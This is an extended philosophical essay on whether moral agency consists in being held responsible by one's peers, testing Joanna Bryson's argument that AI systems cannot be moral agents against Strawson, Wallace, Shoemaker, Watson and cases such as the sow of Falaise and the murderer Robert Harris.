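# Moral agency as being answerable to one's peers, and whether AI systems could be

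## The argument and its terms

A moral agent is a being that can be responsible for what it does. Ordinary adults are the standard example. A storm can flood a house and a newborn can wake the neighbours, but nobody thinks either has done wrong, and philosophers have long disagreed about what makes the difference. Many think it lies in the agent's own powers, such as understanding and self-control. Others start from how people respond to each other when something goes wrong, by blaming, asking for explanations, demanding apologies and sometimes accepting them. In the strongest version of this social approach, moral agents are simply the beings that a community holds responsible, and holding responsible is something peers do to one another. The view descends from P. F. Strawson, the British philosopher who made resentment, gratitude and other "reactive attitudes" central to the subject, and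 from two American philosophers who built on his work, Gary Watson and Stephen Darwall.

One dominant account of responsibility takes the social approach, according to Biopolitical Philosophy's *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025). It treats responsibility as a practice that structures personal relationships and institutions. On this account, to hold someone responsible is to see them as an appropriate target of attitudes like blame and praise, and of institutional responses such as prison.

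### Bryson's argument

In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Joanna Bryson (2026), a computer scientist and Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, applies the social view to AI systems. It was her keynote in May at AAMAS, an international conference for researchers who build autonomous software agents. Her abstract describes people experienced with such systems gaping in horror as ordinary users hand over passwords and credit cards to software that no one has validated.

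In the slides for her talk, Bryson defines an agent as any vector of change, so a chemical agent counts as one. Moral agents are the agents that a society considers responsible for their actions. Responsibility is a property that a society's moral agents assign to each other to uphold that society, and she adds that this "implies a peer relationship". A later slide has the heading "Robots Are Not Peers".

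1. Moral agents are the beings that a community holds responsible.
2. Holding responsible is something that members of a community do to one another.
3. It presupposes expectations that only peers can share.
4. AI systems are not peers.
5. So AI systems cannot bear responsibility, and the people behind them do.

Most of this is close to Bryson's own wording, but the claim about shared expectations is added to fill a gap, since she goes straight from "assign to each other" to "peer". *Artificial Intelligence and Human Cooperation*, another set of her slides, describes moral agents as "approximately peers" who enforce responsibilities on each other, but doesn't explain why enforcement should need peers. The philosophers' explanation is that someone who resents a broken promise expected the other person to keep it and to understand that there was something to keep. Without that shared understanding,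 resentment is misplaced. Bryson's reasons why AI systems fall short concern ownership, design and the way social penalties work on animals like us.

Only half of the conclusion follows from the premises. If AI systems cannot bear responsibility, their makers and users may bear it, or nobody may. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this problem would grow as people lost direct control over what their machines do. He called the result a "responsibility gap", in which it seems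 that someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions. To close the gap, Bryson needs a further premise, and hers is that an AI system is a component of a designed system, which is in turn a component of whatever organisation develops and owns it. On this account, responsibility lies with that organisation, though knowing this may not always be enough to identify a culprit.

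### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and confusing them can make the argument look stronger or weaker than it is. A simple example is enough to separate them. Marta agrees to feed her neighbour Tom's cat while he is away for a week. On the third day she stops, and the cat goes hungry until Tom comes home.

A moral patient is a being to whom others can owe moral consideration, whether or not it is a moral agent. The cat is a moral patient, and Marta owes it care, though it owes her nothing. Tom and Marta are moral agents as well as moral patients.

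Marta's absence is causally responsible for the cat's hunger, which means only that it brought the hunger about. If Tom had bought an automatic feeder and it had jammed, the jam would have been causally responsible in the same sense. Role responsibility is the duty that goes with a task or a position. Marta took it on when she said yes, before anything had gone wrong, and the neighbour on the other side never had it. Both notions overlap with moral responsibility in ordinary speech, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and people use the same word for past fault and for what someone ought to do in the future.

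There are at least three kinds of moral responsibility. The neglect is attributable to Marta if it expresses her own character or judgement, for example because she thought about the cat and decided that a long weekend at the beach mattered more. If she had been unconscious in hospital, Tom could have learned nothing about her from the missed meals. She is answerable if Tom can properly ask her for her reasons. He can ask Marta why she didn't go, but it would make no sense to ask a jammed feeder for its reasons. She is accountable if Tom may demand that she keep her word, and may blame or sanction her for breaking it, for example by taking back the key and telling her what he thinks of her.

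These can occur separately, even in this story. A stranger on a train who hears about the cat may well conclude that Marta is selfish, which is a judgement of attributability. The stranger is hardly in a position to demand an apology, but Tom is, because he has what philosophers call "standing", the authority to make a demand of someone or to blame them for a breach.

Bryson uses "accountability" differently, to mean a society's capacity to trace responsibility, which it achieves through transparency. In Tom's case, the doorbell camera provides this kind of accountability by showing who came to the house and when. This kind can exist without the other. For example, the camera might establish beyond doubt that a feeder jammed on Wednesday at noon, but there would be nobody in the kitchen to blame.

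The peer argument applies most directly to accountability in the philosophers' sense, because accountability involves one party making demands of another and imposing sanctions on it. The argument applies much less to attributability. Its premises allow for a machine whose conduct expresses settled priorities of its own, and which people might therefore judge callous or careful, even if no one could call it to account. So the argument does not show that AI systems cannot bear responsibility, unless responsibility means only accountability.

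### The capacity view

On the rival view, certain capacities make a being a moral agent, and when others hold it responsible they recognise that it already was one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analyses of moral responsibility share at least three conditions: the person had some causal control over the outcome, was able to know and consider the likely consequences, and chose freely. Marta could have walked next door, she knew that cats need feeding, and nobody stopped her. On the capacity view she is to blame from the third day onward, while Tom is still abroad and suspects nothing, and she would be to blame even if he never found out.

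If moral agency depends only on capacities, whether a machine can have it depends on what engineers can build. Daniel Dennett suggested in 1997 that a computer could be morally responsible if it had beliefs about its own beliefs and desires, as the fictional HAL 9000 seems to have. John Sullins proposed in 2006 that a robot would be a full moral agent if it could do a human nurse's work on its own and understood its duties in the health system. Their critics mostly agree that capacities decide the question, but argue that machines lack the necessary ones. Carissa Véliz calls computers "moral zombies" because they have no sentience, and Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä hold that engineering and programming undermine the autonomy that moral agency needs. On the peer view, a robot nurse that met all of Sullins's conditions would still need to be admitted to a community whose members answer to one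 another.

The capacity view explains how a community can get responsibility wrong, either by blaming a being that lacks the relevant capacities or by failing to blame one that has them. It is less helpful for deciding which capacities count. There is little agreement on whether acting freely takes rationality, emotion, intentionality, cognition or some mixture. A defender of the social view can answer that the capacities that matter are the ones without which demands and blame make no sense. These would include the ability to understand a complaint but not, for example, a good memory for numbers. If that is right, the two views are closer than they look, though how close depends on what "holds responsible" means in the opening premise.

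### The sow of Falaise

The premise can be read descriptively, so that moral agents are whichever beings a community in fact holds responsible, or normatively, so that they are the beings it *properly* holds responsible. Bryson's wording suggests the descriptive reading, as does her older definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a moral agent as "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions". A killing in fourteenth-century Normandy shows why the descriptive reading is inadequate.

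On 9 January 1386 the hangman of Falaise acknowledged payment of ten sous and ten deniers for dragging a sow to the place of justice and hanging her. The sow, about three years old, had killed Jonnet le Macon's son, a baby of about three months, by eating his face as he lay in his crib. Executed Today's *The Sow of Falaise* (2013) prints the text of the hangman's receipt, which is the only primary source for the case. Better-known details, such as the sow going to the gallows in a man's clothes, come from later writers. E. P. Evans included that one in his 1906 account, which Leiden Medievalists Blog's *Homicidal Hogs* retells, but the historian Paul Friedland found no factual basis for such additions. Even the trial is inferred from the hanging. In *Casting Justice Before Swine*, Gins (2023) counts over 200 documented proceedings of this kind in premodern Europe but uses the word "trial"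 with caution, because the records do not always show whether a formal procedure preceded the punishment.

It is unclear whether anyone at Falaise held the sow responsible. The town may only have wanted to be rid of a dangerous animal, as courts today order the destruction of dangerous dogs. Comparable records from elsewhere in France suggest that courts had more in mind than public safety. MacGregor (2019), in *Criminalising Animals in Medieval France*, found that clerks tended to write "murder" where they might have written "homicide", and murder in the law of the time meant a planned or hidden killing. A pig at Pont-de-l'Arche spent 146 days in prison in 1349 at two deniers a day, the same rate as a man held there on suspicion of stealing cloth. At Savigny in 1457, where a full record survives, the court heard witnesses and condemned a sow for killing a five-year-old boy. It dealt separately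 with her six piglets because nobody could prove that they had eaten from the body. This looks much like holding individuals responsible. But MacGregor also warns that the receipts do not show why people executed animals, and Gins raises the possibility that in the Middle Ages a criminal did not have to be a legal person.

The philosophical point holds despite the uncertainty. Suppose the people of Falaise blamed the sow as wholeheartedly as they would have blamed a human killer. On the descriptive reading, she was then a moral agent. Yet she had no idea that killing a child was forbidden, or that she was being hanged for it. The natural verdict is that the town was mistaken about her, but the descriptive reading doesn't allow for such a mistake. Nor does it allow that a community could be mistaken in refusing to recognise someone who plainly was a moral agent.

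The sow does qualify under some definitions. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed counting artificial agents as moral agents that are accountable but not responsible. They compared such agents to dogs, which people correct or punish. Under their proposal, machines that behave badly can be modified or deleted. By that standard, the hangman of Falaise held the sow accountable. But this is another sense of "accountable", which amounts to control. Tom wants Marta to see that she let him down, not to be corrected the way a feeder is reset.

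The descriptive reading also doesn't support Bryson's conclusion. If moral agency consists in what a society happens to do, AI systems lack it only until enough people start blaming them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bryson accepts that a society could at some point deem certain computer systems moral agents, but she sees no coherent reason to build machines that human beings would have to compete with for that status. That is a recommendation about what to build and whom to blame, so it belongs with the normative reading. To get from that recommendation to the claim that AI systems cannot be moral agents, she needs a standard for when it is proper to hold something responsible. Biopolitical Philosophy's definition relies on the word "appropriate" without giving such a standard, and the peer argument has to get one from the meaning of "peer".

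### Four things that "peer" may mean

A peer here is a fellow member of a community whose members are accountable to one another. This definition leaves open what membership requires, and Bryson's slides suggest several different answers.

One candidate is comprehension, the ability to understand a demand and reply to it. When Tom complains to Marta, he assumes that she will understand him and may offer an explanation he had not thought of. On the slide where Bryson denies that robots are peers, she sorts beings partly by whether they "can know and execute law", a demanding version of the same idea.

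A peer must also be susceptible, meaning that blame or penalty can move them. Marta may be ashamed, or she may only want to keep a useful neighbour on her side, and either is enough. If nothing Tom said or did could affect her, his reproach would be pointless. The two conditions need not go together, as Bryson's example of parrots shows. She writes that parrots are intrinsically concerned with social status and take part morally in human households, but will never take part in human law. A parrot can mind being shut out of the room without understanding what it is being blamed for.

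Another condition is reciprocity, the standing to make demands in return. Marta can point out that Tom let her tomatoes die last August. This condition is the closest to Bryson's phrase about moral agents assigning responsibility "to each other". It differs in kind from comprehension and susceptibility because other people can withhold it. If the whole street decided that Marta's complaints did not count, she would lose that standing without becoming any less intelligent or sensitive.

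Comparable power means that neither party can ignore or overpower the other. If Marta owned the building and could evict Tom at a week's notice, he might think it wiser to say nothing about the cat. Bryson puts corporations and governments under the heading "Enforcement occurs between peers", and says antitrust law was originally meant to keep companies manageable by a democracy. In the 2026 slides she describes European competition rules for large technology firms as a way of "maintaining peer status". So a company can apparently stop being a peer, in her sense, just by growing too big.

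Comprehension and susceptibility are capacities, or close to it, so a peer view that required only these would be hard to distinguish from a capacity view with a well-chosen list of capacities. Reciprocity and comparable power, however, are relations. If moral agency also requires them, the peer view is a distinct position, but it risks denying moral agency to people whom others have silenced or made powerless.

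The choice of meaning also affects whether the argument is valid, because "peer" has to mean the same thing in the premise that holding someone responsible requires peers and in the premise that AI systems are not peers. It is quite plausible both that blame is pointless when its target can't understand it and that present AI systems have no standing to make demands of their users, but no conclusion follows from these two claims together, because they rely on different senses of "peer". The cases that follow test the four conditions one by one.

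## Strawson's trodden hand and what it is to hold someone responsible

Nadia drops her keys on a crowded railway platform and kneels to pick them up, and a man treads on her hand. If he did it by accident while bending down to help, she will wince and tell him not to worry. If he saw the hand and didn't care, the pain may be no worse, but she will resent him. The example is adapted from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He used it to show how much people care about the attitudes behind what others do to them, whether it harms or benefits them. Nadia would be grateful to a stranger who crossed the platform to return her keys, but not to one who happened to kick them back towards her.

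Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings and some kinds of love "reactive attitudes". They are natural human reactions to other people's goodwill, ill will or indifference. They also express the demand people generally make for some degree of goodwill or regard from those they deal with. How much they demand depends on the relationship. Nadia demands that strangers watch where they put their feet, and she would demand much more of a friend. She resents someone who seems to flout her demand. A man who asks Nadia to forgive him admits that she could properly resent the attitude he showed, and disowns it for the future. If she forgives him, she accepts this and gives up her resentment.

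The demand also has an impersonal form and a self-directed one. A bystander who saw the man tread on Nadia's hand may be indignant on her behalf, and the man himself may feel guilty. Strawson thought that these attitudes go together. Someone who resented every slight to himself but never felt indignant for anyone else would be a "moral solipsist", which he considered barely conceivable. The impersonal form matters to the social view of moral agency because it lets the whole community, not only Nadia, take part in holding the man responsible.

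The essay contributed to a debate about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events fix everything that happens, including every choice. "Pessimists" held that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame. "Optimists" replied that blame and punishment would still be justified because they help regulate behaviour. Strawson had some sympathy with the optimists but thought their account left out something vital. Usefulness would equally justify training a horse not to step on people, but Nadia's resentment is not an attempt to train anyone.

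### Excuses, exemptions and the objective attitude

Suppose it turns out that someone pushed the man. He has an excuse, so Nadia stops resenting him, but she otherwise regards him as she did before. Strawson's other examples of excuses include "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realized" and "They left him no alternative". All of them show that the injury was consistent with the regard Nadia demands. She still demands it of him, and he turns out to have met the demand.

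An exemption changes how Nadia sees the man himself. Suppose he has a delusion that the other people on the platform are not real. She has no reason to think he showed her any regard, but she stops demanding it. Strawson's exemptions cover young children, people with severe mental illness, people whose behaviour is compulsive and people wholly incapable of guilt. A less important group covers temporary states, such as hypnosis or great strain, in which someone "wasn't himself".

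When we exempt someone from responsibility, we tend to take what Strawson called the "objective attitude" towards him. We see him as a subject for treatment or an object of social policy, someone to manage, cure, train or perhaps simply avoid. We may fear him, pity him or even feel some kinds of love for him, but we can't resent him, feel grateful to him or forgive him. Strawson argued that we can fight or negotiate with such a person, but not quarrel or reason with him.

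People sometimes take the objective attitude to ordinary adults too, out of curiosity, as an aid to policy or as a refuge from the strains of involvement. By the end of the week, Nadia may see her fellow commuters mainly as a crowd to be managed. Strawson thought that human beings cannot keep this up for long, and he based his answer to the pessimist on this limit. He argued that determinism would not mean that everyone always has an excuse, since that would require universal goodwill. Nor would it mean that everyone is abnormal, because abnormality cannot be the universal condition. It could undermine blame only by leading people to take the objective attitude to everyone all the time, which Strawson found "practically inconceivable". He added that even if people could choose to live that way, they would have to decide by weighing the gains and losses to human life, and the truth of determinism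 would be irrelevant.

Strawson anticipated much of Bryson's opening premise, that moral agents are the beings a community holds responsible. He wrote that when people see someone wholly objectively, they do not see him as a morally responsible agent or as a member of the moral community, and he treated the two as much the same thing. But this describes how people see someone, and they can be wrong. *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (Biopolitical Philosophy, 2025) summarises a related worry that the philosopher Jules Holroyd raises about Strawson's list of exemptions. Strawson defines responsibility by existing practice, and Holroyd argues that such a view is ill-equipped to accommodate the standpoints of neurodivergent people. If the practice wrongly treats them as people to manage, a standard drawn entirely from that practice gives them no grounds for objecting.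 The people of Falaise may have made the opposite mistake when they blamed a sow.

### Wallace on expectations

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), the Berkeley philosopher R. Jay Wallace gave a more exact account of the demand. He later described the book, in *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence* (2024), as an attempt to develop a theme from Strawson's essay. On Wallace's account, to hold someone to an expectation is to be disposed to feel a reactive attitude if they breach it, or to think that such an attitude would be appropriate. This is different from predicting that they will meet it. Nadia may predict that somebody will tread on her hand if she kneels on that platform at rush hour, and still hold everyone to the expectation that they take care.

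The second alternative covers cases in which the feeling is missing. Nadia may be too tired to resent the man and still think he deserves resentment. She may also be angry at him while knowing that somebody pushed him. *Feeling Good*, a review of Wallace's book in First Things, notes that he carefully distinguishes having a reactive emotion from its being appropriate. So a community can hold someone responsible without much anger, and anger alone does not show that anyone is to blame.

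Bryson's third step says that holding someone responsible presupposes expectations that only peers can share. If holding someone responsible means holding them to an expectation, the step is right that expectations are needed. When Nadia stubs her toe on a loose paving stone, she may swear at it, but she normally doesn't think it owed her any care. However, this doesn't show that the expectations must be shared, or that only peers can share them. The man on the platform may sincerely believe that people who kneel in a crowd deserve what they get, and Nadia can still hold him to an expectation he doesn't share. To show that the parties must be peers, the argument needs something like Gary Watson's claim that blame addresses a demand to someone who can understand it, or Stephen Darwall's claim that the two have equal authority to make demands.

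Wallace also held that holding someone responsible is appropriate only when it is fair. It would be unfair to blame the man if someone pushed him, because he did nothing that the expectation ruled out. It would also be unfair to hold someone to a moral demand if they lacked what Wallace called "reflective self-control", the power to grasp moral reasons and act on them. The social account therefore depends on capacities too. A defender of the capacity view could accept almost all of it and ask only whether these powers make the man responsible or merely make it fair to hold him responsible.

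The account also may not cover every way of holding someone responsible. In *Holding others responsible*, Macnamara distinguishes holding responsible as "deep moral appraisal" from holding responsible as accountability, and argues that separating the two reveals an awkwardness in Wallace's theory. The distinction resembles the one between attributability and accountability, and expectations and their breach seem to fit accountability better.

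### Which comes first

Both sides in the dispute over the order of explanation can accept the following equivalence, in which "blameworthy" has the sense that goes with accountability:

*A person is blameworthy for something if and only if it is fitting to be angry with them for it.*

Philosophers disagree about whether being responsible explains being held responsible, or the other way round. On the capacity view, anger is fitting because the person is already responsible. David Brink and Dana Nelkin defend a version of this view, which they call "realist". They require that the person can recognise reasons and act on them, and that the situation leaves the person enough control, which duress may take away. Strawsonians often claim instead, as De Mesel and Heyndels note in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, that the practice of holding people responsible determines the facts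 about who is responsible.

In *Response-Dependent Responsibility* (2017), the philosopher David Shoemaker defends a version of this reversal. He admits that the realist view seems more natural, but argues that it is false. He begins with funny things, such as Laurel and Hardy failing to get a piano up the stairs, a ketchup bottle that makes a farting noise and Swift's *A Modest Proposal*. It is hard to find a property that they share. Incongruity is one candidate, but a Dalí painting is incongruous and may only baffle people. Harmless surprise is another, but if Shoemaker surprised his partner by shaving his head while they were apart for the day, it would be funny only if he shaved just the front half. He concludes that what unites funny things is that they merit amusement. Meriting amusement is different from amusing most people, since a comedian can be popular without being funny.

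He then makes the same argument about blame. The obvious conditions for being blameworthy, that a person acts knowingly, voluntarily and under their own control, seem neither necessary nor sufficient. A roofer who tosses heavy slates to the ground without checking, and just misses a passer-by, seems blameworthy even though it never occurred to him that he was doing anything wrong. So does a man in a cinema who laughs each time a husband in the film beats his wife, although he never chose to find it funny. And if two drivers text at the wheel with equal recklessness and one hits a dog that runs into the road, many people would blame that driver more, though the two match in knowledge, control and attitude. Shoemaker concludes that the only thing uniting everything blameworthy is that it merits anger.

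He supports his rejection of the knowledge condition with surveys he ran with David Faraci. One of their cases concerned a dictator's son who grows up sharing his father's values and beats peasants on a whim. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated his blameworthiness at about 5, compared with about 6 for a figure much like the father. Never having learned better seems to have reduced his blame only slightly. But Shoemaker concedes that the respondents may not have been thinking of accountability, so the surveys are weak evidence about when anger is fitting.

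A realist has replies to the other examples. The roofer and the man in the cinema both show too little regard for other people, which may be the common property that Shoemaker says is missing. The two drivers show equally little regard, but several philosophers deny that the unlucky one deserves more blame. Shoemaker accepts that lack of regard can make anger fitting in a particular case, but he thinks it does so only because human beings are built to respond to it with anger. Both sides can therefore say that Nadia's anger is fitting because the man disregarded her hand, but they disagree about why disregard matters.

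Shoemaker's explanation has its own difficulty. If people were built to be angry with those who stammer, stammering would not become blameworthy. He can reply that such a sense of anger would be defective, just as a sense of humour can be, and he allows that objective facts can make one person's sensibility better than another's. But these facts concern how well a sensibility is attuned to what is blameworthy, so relying on them comes close to assuming the blameworthiness that anger was supposed to explain. A realist would say that a good sensibility detects who was already responsible.

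Patrick Todd, another critic of the reversal, raises a different problem. According to the abstract of his 2023 talk in Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy*, a response-dependent theory offers no reply to the incompatibilist, who thinks that determinism would rule out responsibility. An incompatibilist can agree that the blameworthy is whatever merits anger, and then say that nobody merits it in a deterministic world. So even if Shoemaker is right about the order of explanation, this doesn't settle the argument Strawson wanted to settle. Heyndels and De Mesel also observe in *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility* that Shoemaker deals only with blameworthiness and anger. An account of moral agents in general would have to cover praise and gratitude as well.

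### The hermit

A hermit has lived alone in a mountain valley for twenty years. One night he hears a walker with a broken leg calling from a ravine. He understands the calls and could easily take down water and a rope, but he dislikes company and goes back to sleep. The walker dies two days later without learning that anyone heard. Nobody else ever finds out, and the hermit feels no guilt.

Nobody holds the hermit responsible, yet he seems clearly blameworthy, so he is a further counterexample to the descriptive reading of step 1. Realists can easily explain why he is blameworthy, because he knew what was happening, could have helped and chose not to. Shoemaker can reach the same verdict, because on his view anger at the hermit would be fitting even though nobody is in a position to feel it, just as a joke can be funny when nobody hears it. The case therefore does not decide between Shoemaker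 and the realists.

A hermit who had never belonged to any community would be a harder case. Michael Zimmerman (2016), in *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, argued that no interpretation of the slogan "there can be no moral responsibility without a moral community" captures a significant truth. Benjamin De Mesel (2017), in *Is Moral Responsibility Essentially Interpersonal?*, a defence of Strawson, sets out two definitions that Zimmerman considered:

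1. A person is responsible for something if there is some other person for whom it is appropriate to adopt a reactive attitude towards them because of it.
2. A person is responsible for something if it would be appropriate for another person to do so, *were* there such a person and were certain conditions met.

The first fails if nobody is left who could properly blame the hermit. The second gives the right verdict, but it would also allow someone to be responsible even if no other person had ever existed. Zimmerman concluded that little of the slogan was left. He drew a comparison with the view that a thing is good if it would be appropriate for a suitable person to favour it. Nobody would infer from that view that value is "personal" in any interesting sense.

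De Mesel accepts the second definition and denies that it makes the slogan trivial. "Interpersonal" means having to do with relationships and communication, and any mention of resentment involves these, however many people exist. He also doubts that a person who had never known others could be a moral agent, except as a bare logical possibility of the kind Strawson didn't think worth considering. Zimmerman had cited research suggesting that infants may have an innate moral sense. De Mesel answers that none of this research shows such a sense maturing in isolation, and that one of the papers describes moral understanding as built through social interaction. Zimmerman replied in *Strawson or Straw Man?* (2017), which also addresses the charge that he had misdescribed Strawson's view.

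De Mesel's point about development is plausible, but it concerns how human beings become responsible. The man in the valley presumably learned as a child what a cry for help means, and he still knows it after twenty years alone. His case gives no reason to think that a being who gained the same understanding another way would be less responsible. On artificial beings, De Mesel quotes the philosopher Peter Hacker, who wrote that it would take "a decision, not a discovery" to settle whether to call manufactured beings with abilities like ours "persons". A realist about responsibility would disagree, at least about whether such beings could be to blame. If their capacities determine whether they can be, people could investigate whether a machine has those capacities, and could get the answer wrong.

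If the realists are right, step 1 still correctly identifies moral agents as the beings whom it would be *appropriate* to hold responsible, but it no longer explains what makes them moral agents. The community's practice becomes evidence that can mislead, as Brink and Nelkin say the reactive attitudes are evidence. Bryson could not infer that AI systems aren't moral agents from the fact that no community treats them as members. She would have to show that they lack the capacities that make blame fitting. Shoemaker's view preserves more of step 1, since it holds that fitting responses make people blameworthy, but it doesn't require them to be peers either. Anger at the hermit is fitting because he ignored the walker's calls, and it would be just as fitting if he had no standing to complain about anyone else.

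The example of the trodden hand isolates the role of comprehension. Nadia and the man can be equals in power and standing in every version of the story, but her resentment loses its point if he could not understand that he was supposed to spare her hand. The hermit example shows that the ability to understand a demand at the time of acting is what counts, whether or not anyone ever makes one.

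## Robert Harris, a murderer who may not have understood moral demands

The man on the railway platform could at least have understood Nadia's complaint. In "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987), Gary Watson tested Strawson's view on Robert Alton Harris, who was then on death row in California for murdering two boys and who perhaps could not have understood such a complaint.

On 5 July 1978 Harris and his brother Daniel were about to rob a bank in San Diego and wanted a getaway car. John Mayeski, 15, and Michael Baker, 16, were eating hamburgers in a Ford parked across the road. According to the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Harris* (1981), Harris got into the back seat with a pistol, and the brothers took the boys to a fire trail near a lake. He told them no one would be hurt. The boys offered to wait at the top of the hill, report the car stolen and give the police a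 misleading description, and Harris approved. As they walked away he shot Mayeski in the back. He ran after Baker, found him screaming in the brush and shot him four times. Afterwards he ate the rest of the boys' food and laughed at Daniel for not having the stomach to join him. He also amused himself by imagining he was a police officer reporting the deaths to the boys' families.

Watson took the story from a newspaper profile by Miles Corwin. Other inmates on death row disliked Harris so much that they planned a party for his execution. Most readers will feel little but indignation at this point. Watson then describes Harris's childhood, which Robert H. Wallace (not the R. Jay Wallace who wrote about expectations) retells in *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil* (2019). Harris was born early because his father, who suspected an affair, had kicked his pregnant mother in the stomach.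 The father beat all the children and sexually assaulted the daughters. The mother came to blame Robert for the way her husband treated her, and she kicked him away when he tried to touch her. One sister remembered him as the most sensitive of the children, and said he cried when the hunter shot Bambi's mother. At 14 he was sent to a youth detention centre for stealing a car. He was raped there several times, and he twice tried to kill himself.

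Watson described the result as ambivalence. Sympathy for Harris as a boy doesn't replace anger at him as a man, and a reader who feels both may be unable to reconcile them.

It isn't obvious why Harris's childhood should matter, since many people with terrible childhoods harm nobody. One possibility is that abuse damages a person's grasp of right and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Susan Wolf, who invented the dictator's son that Shoemaker and Faraci used in their survey, thought the son's upbringing mattered only because it left him unable to appreciate that his conduct was wrong. Harris's childhood would then be evidence about what he could understand, and irrelevant if he understood perfectly well. The childhood may also affect the people who blame him. Watson thought it induces an uncomfortable sense of equality with Harris, because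 anyone might have turned out the same way, and readers may start to doubt that it is their place to blame him. The philosopher Craig Agule argues that blame and sympathy are both fitting in such cases, though they conflict. He thinks the cases raise questions about whether and how to blame, but give little direct insight into responsibility itself.

The real Harris is harder to interpret than the Harris described in the philosophical literature. At his trial he said he was sorry, and a deputy sheriff testified that he had seemed remorseful in jail. But he also admitted telling a visitor that his lawyer wanted him to express remorse and that he wasn't going to. The Los Angeles Times' *Harris Describes Himself as ‘Caring Human Being’* (1990) reported that, twelve years after the murders, he told a radio station he was "very tore up" about them and had become a "very caring human being". He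 had an obvious reason to say so, because his appeals were running out, and California executed him in 1992.

### Blame as moral address

Strawson listed the people we exempt from resentment, such as young children, but didn't say which abilities they lack. Watson proposed that blame is a form of moral address. To resent someone is to begin to tell them, roughly, "you owed me better than that", and such a demand makes sense only if they can understand it. Because the demand is moral, someone with little moral understanding may follow every word and still miss what the speaker is complaining about.

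Colleen Macnamara later gave the argument a more exact form, which Robert Wallace sets out:

1. Morally responsible agents are eligible candidates for praise and blame.
2. Praise and blame, as reactive attitudes, are forms of communication, and typically they address the person praised or blamed.
3. So a candidate for praise or blame must be a candidate for being addressed.
4. So a candidate for praise or blame must be able to understand what these attitudes communicate.

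Wallace takes understanding to mean knowing what response the attitude calls for. When someone is indignant with you, the right response is guilt and a wish to make amends, and you can know this without feeling guilty. On his reading, Macnamara also requires a kind of susceptibility, because she thinks a proper target of blame is one who actually has the right response. This difference matters for Harris, who may have known well what other people wanted him to feel.

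People resent the dead, who can't hear them, and this is an obvious objection to Watson's proposal. The proposal can still hold if what matters is whether the dead man could have understood the demand when he acted. The hermit's case also suggested that this is the relevant time.

Harris himself poses a harder problem. Watson observed that people who express their indignation to such a man can expect silence or contempt. Harris was evil largely because he had rejected the community whose members make moral demands of one another. But if that community includes only people who can be addressed in this way, he seems to have put himself outside it, and his extreme evil would exempt him from blame. *Moral responsibility and evil* describes a similar paradox, in which the worse the deed, the more we want to blame whoever did it and the more we doubt that they were sane enough to be responsible.

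Michael McKenna, another philosopher in Strawson's tradition, answered that Harris must have understood the community's values, since he could not have mocked them otherwise. The court's account of the case supports McKenna. Harris's joke about the police officer depends on knowing how the news would affect the boys' parents. In jail, he presided over a mock trial that found another prisoner guilty of cowardice, then took part in the sexual assault that served as the sentence. At his own trial, he said he had confessed only to protect his brother. If this was a lie, it suggests he knew that people think better of someone who is loyal. So he could use the language of guilt and excuse, even if he saw it only as a way to manipulate people.

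Robert Wallace accepts that Harris was blameworthy but thinks McKenna's answer leaves something out. He imagines Charles, a boy who keeps cheating at baseball and doesn't care when the other children complain. After a while they stop complaining and no longer let him play. They stop because complaining does no good, not because they think he is innocent, and this is a reasonable way to treat someone who understands and doesn't care. When Watson called blame "pointless" in cases like Harris's, he conflated demands the other person can't understand with demands the person understands but that do no good. Only the first kind of failure looks like a reason to exempt anyone, and if McKenna is right, it doesn't apply to Harris.

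### Psychopaths and protest

The puzzle remains for anyone who really can't understand moral demands, and philosophers have mostly pursued it by discussing psychopaths. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by a lack of empathy and remorse, and often by persistent antisocial behaviour. As Talbert acknowledges in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (2021), the psychopath in these arguments is an idealised figure. He is rational in most respects but constitutionally unable to see someone else's pain as a reason not to cause it. It is doubtful that Harris was like this, because he cried over Bambi's mother as a boy and so seems to have had, at least once, the response that the idealised psychopath lacks.

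In "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011), Watson argued that psychopaths' cruelty is attributable to them, since they can reflect on what they do and stand behind it, and some enjoy causing pain. But he held that they are not accountable for it, because they lack the capacity for mutual recognition that would make it intelligible to hold them to moral demands. This removes some of the paradox about evil, because we can seriously judge a man to be cruel without supposing that he could have responded to moral demands.

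Neil Levy also doubts that psychopaths are accountable. His *Psychopaths and blame* argues that even a psychopath who has learned what morality requires does not properly appreciate what it means to harm a person, so his acts can't express the full contempt that they would if someone else did them. Dana Nelkin goes further and denies that psychopaths are cruel. She uses Watson's example of Psychlops, an invented creature whose only thoughts about reasons concern what would be tasty to eat. If Psychlops kills you, it has in a sense judged that your death doesn't matter, but it is too simple to be malicious. It fails to respect you without disrespecting you. Nelkin thinks the psychopath's failure may be of the same kind, because other people's interests don't count as reasons for him either.

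Matthew Talbert replies that a psychopath is much more like an ordinary wrongdoer than like Psychlops. A psychopath lives among other people as a colleague or a relative, weighs reasons, and can oppose someone's interests precisely because they are hers. Talbert asks you to imagine two people who each knowingly injure you because it suits their plans, without considering whether this is justified. One could have understood your objection if she had stopped to consider it, and the other, a psychopath, could not. Both foresaw your injury and acted for the same reasons, so Talbert doesn't think the first person's unused ability makes her the only one you may resent.

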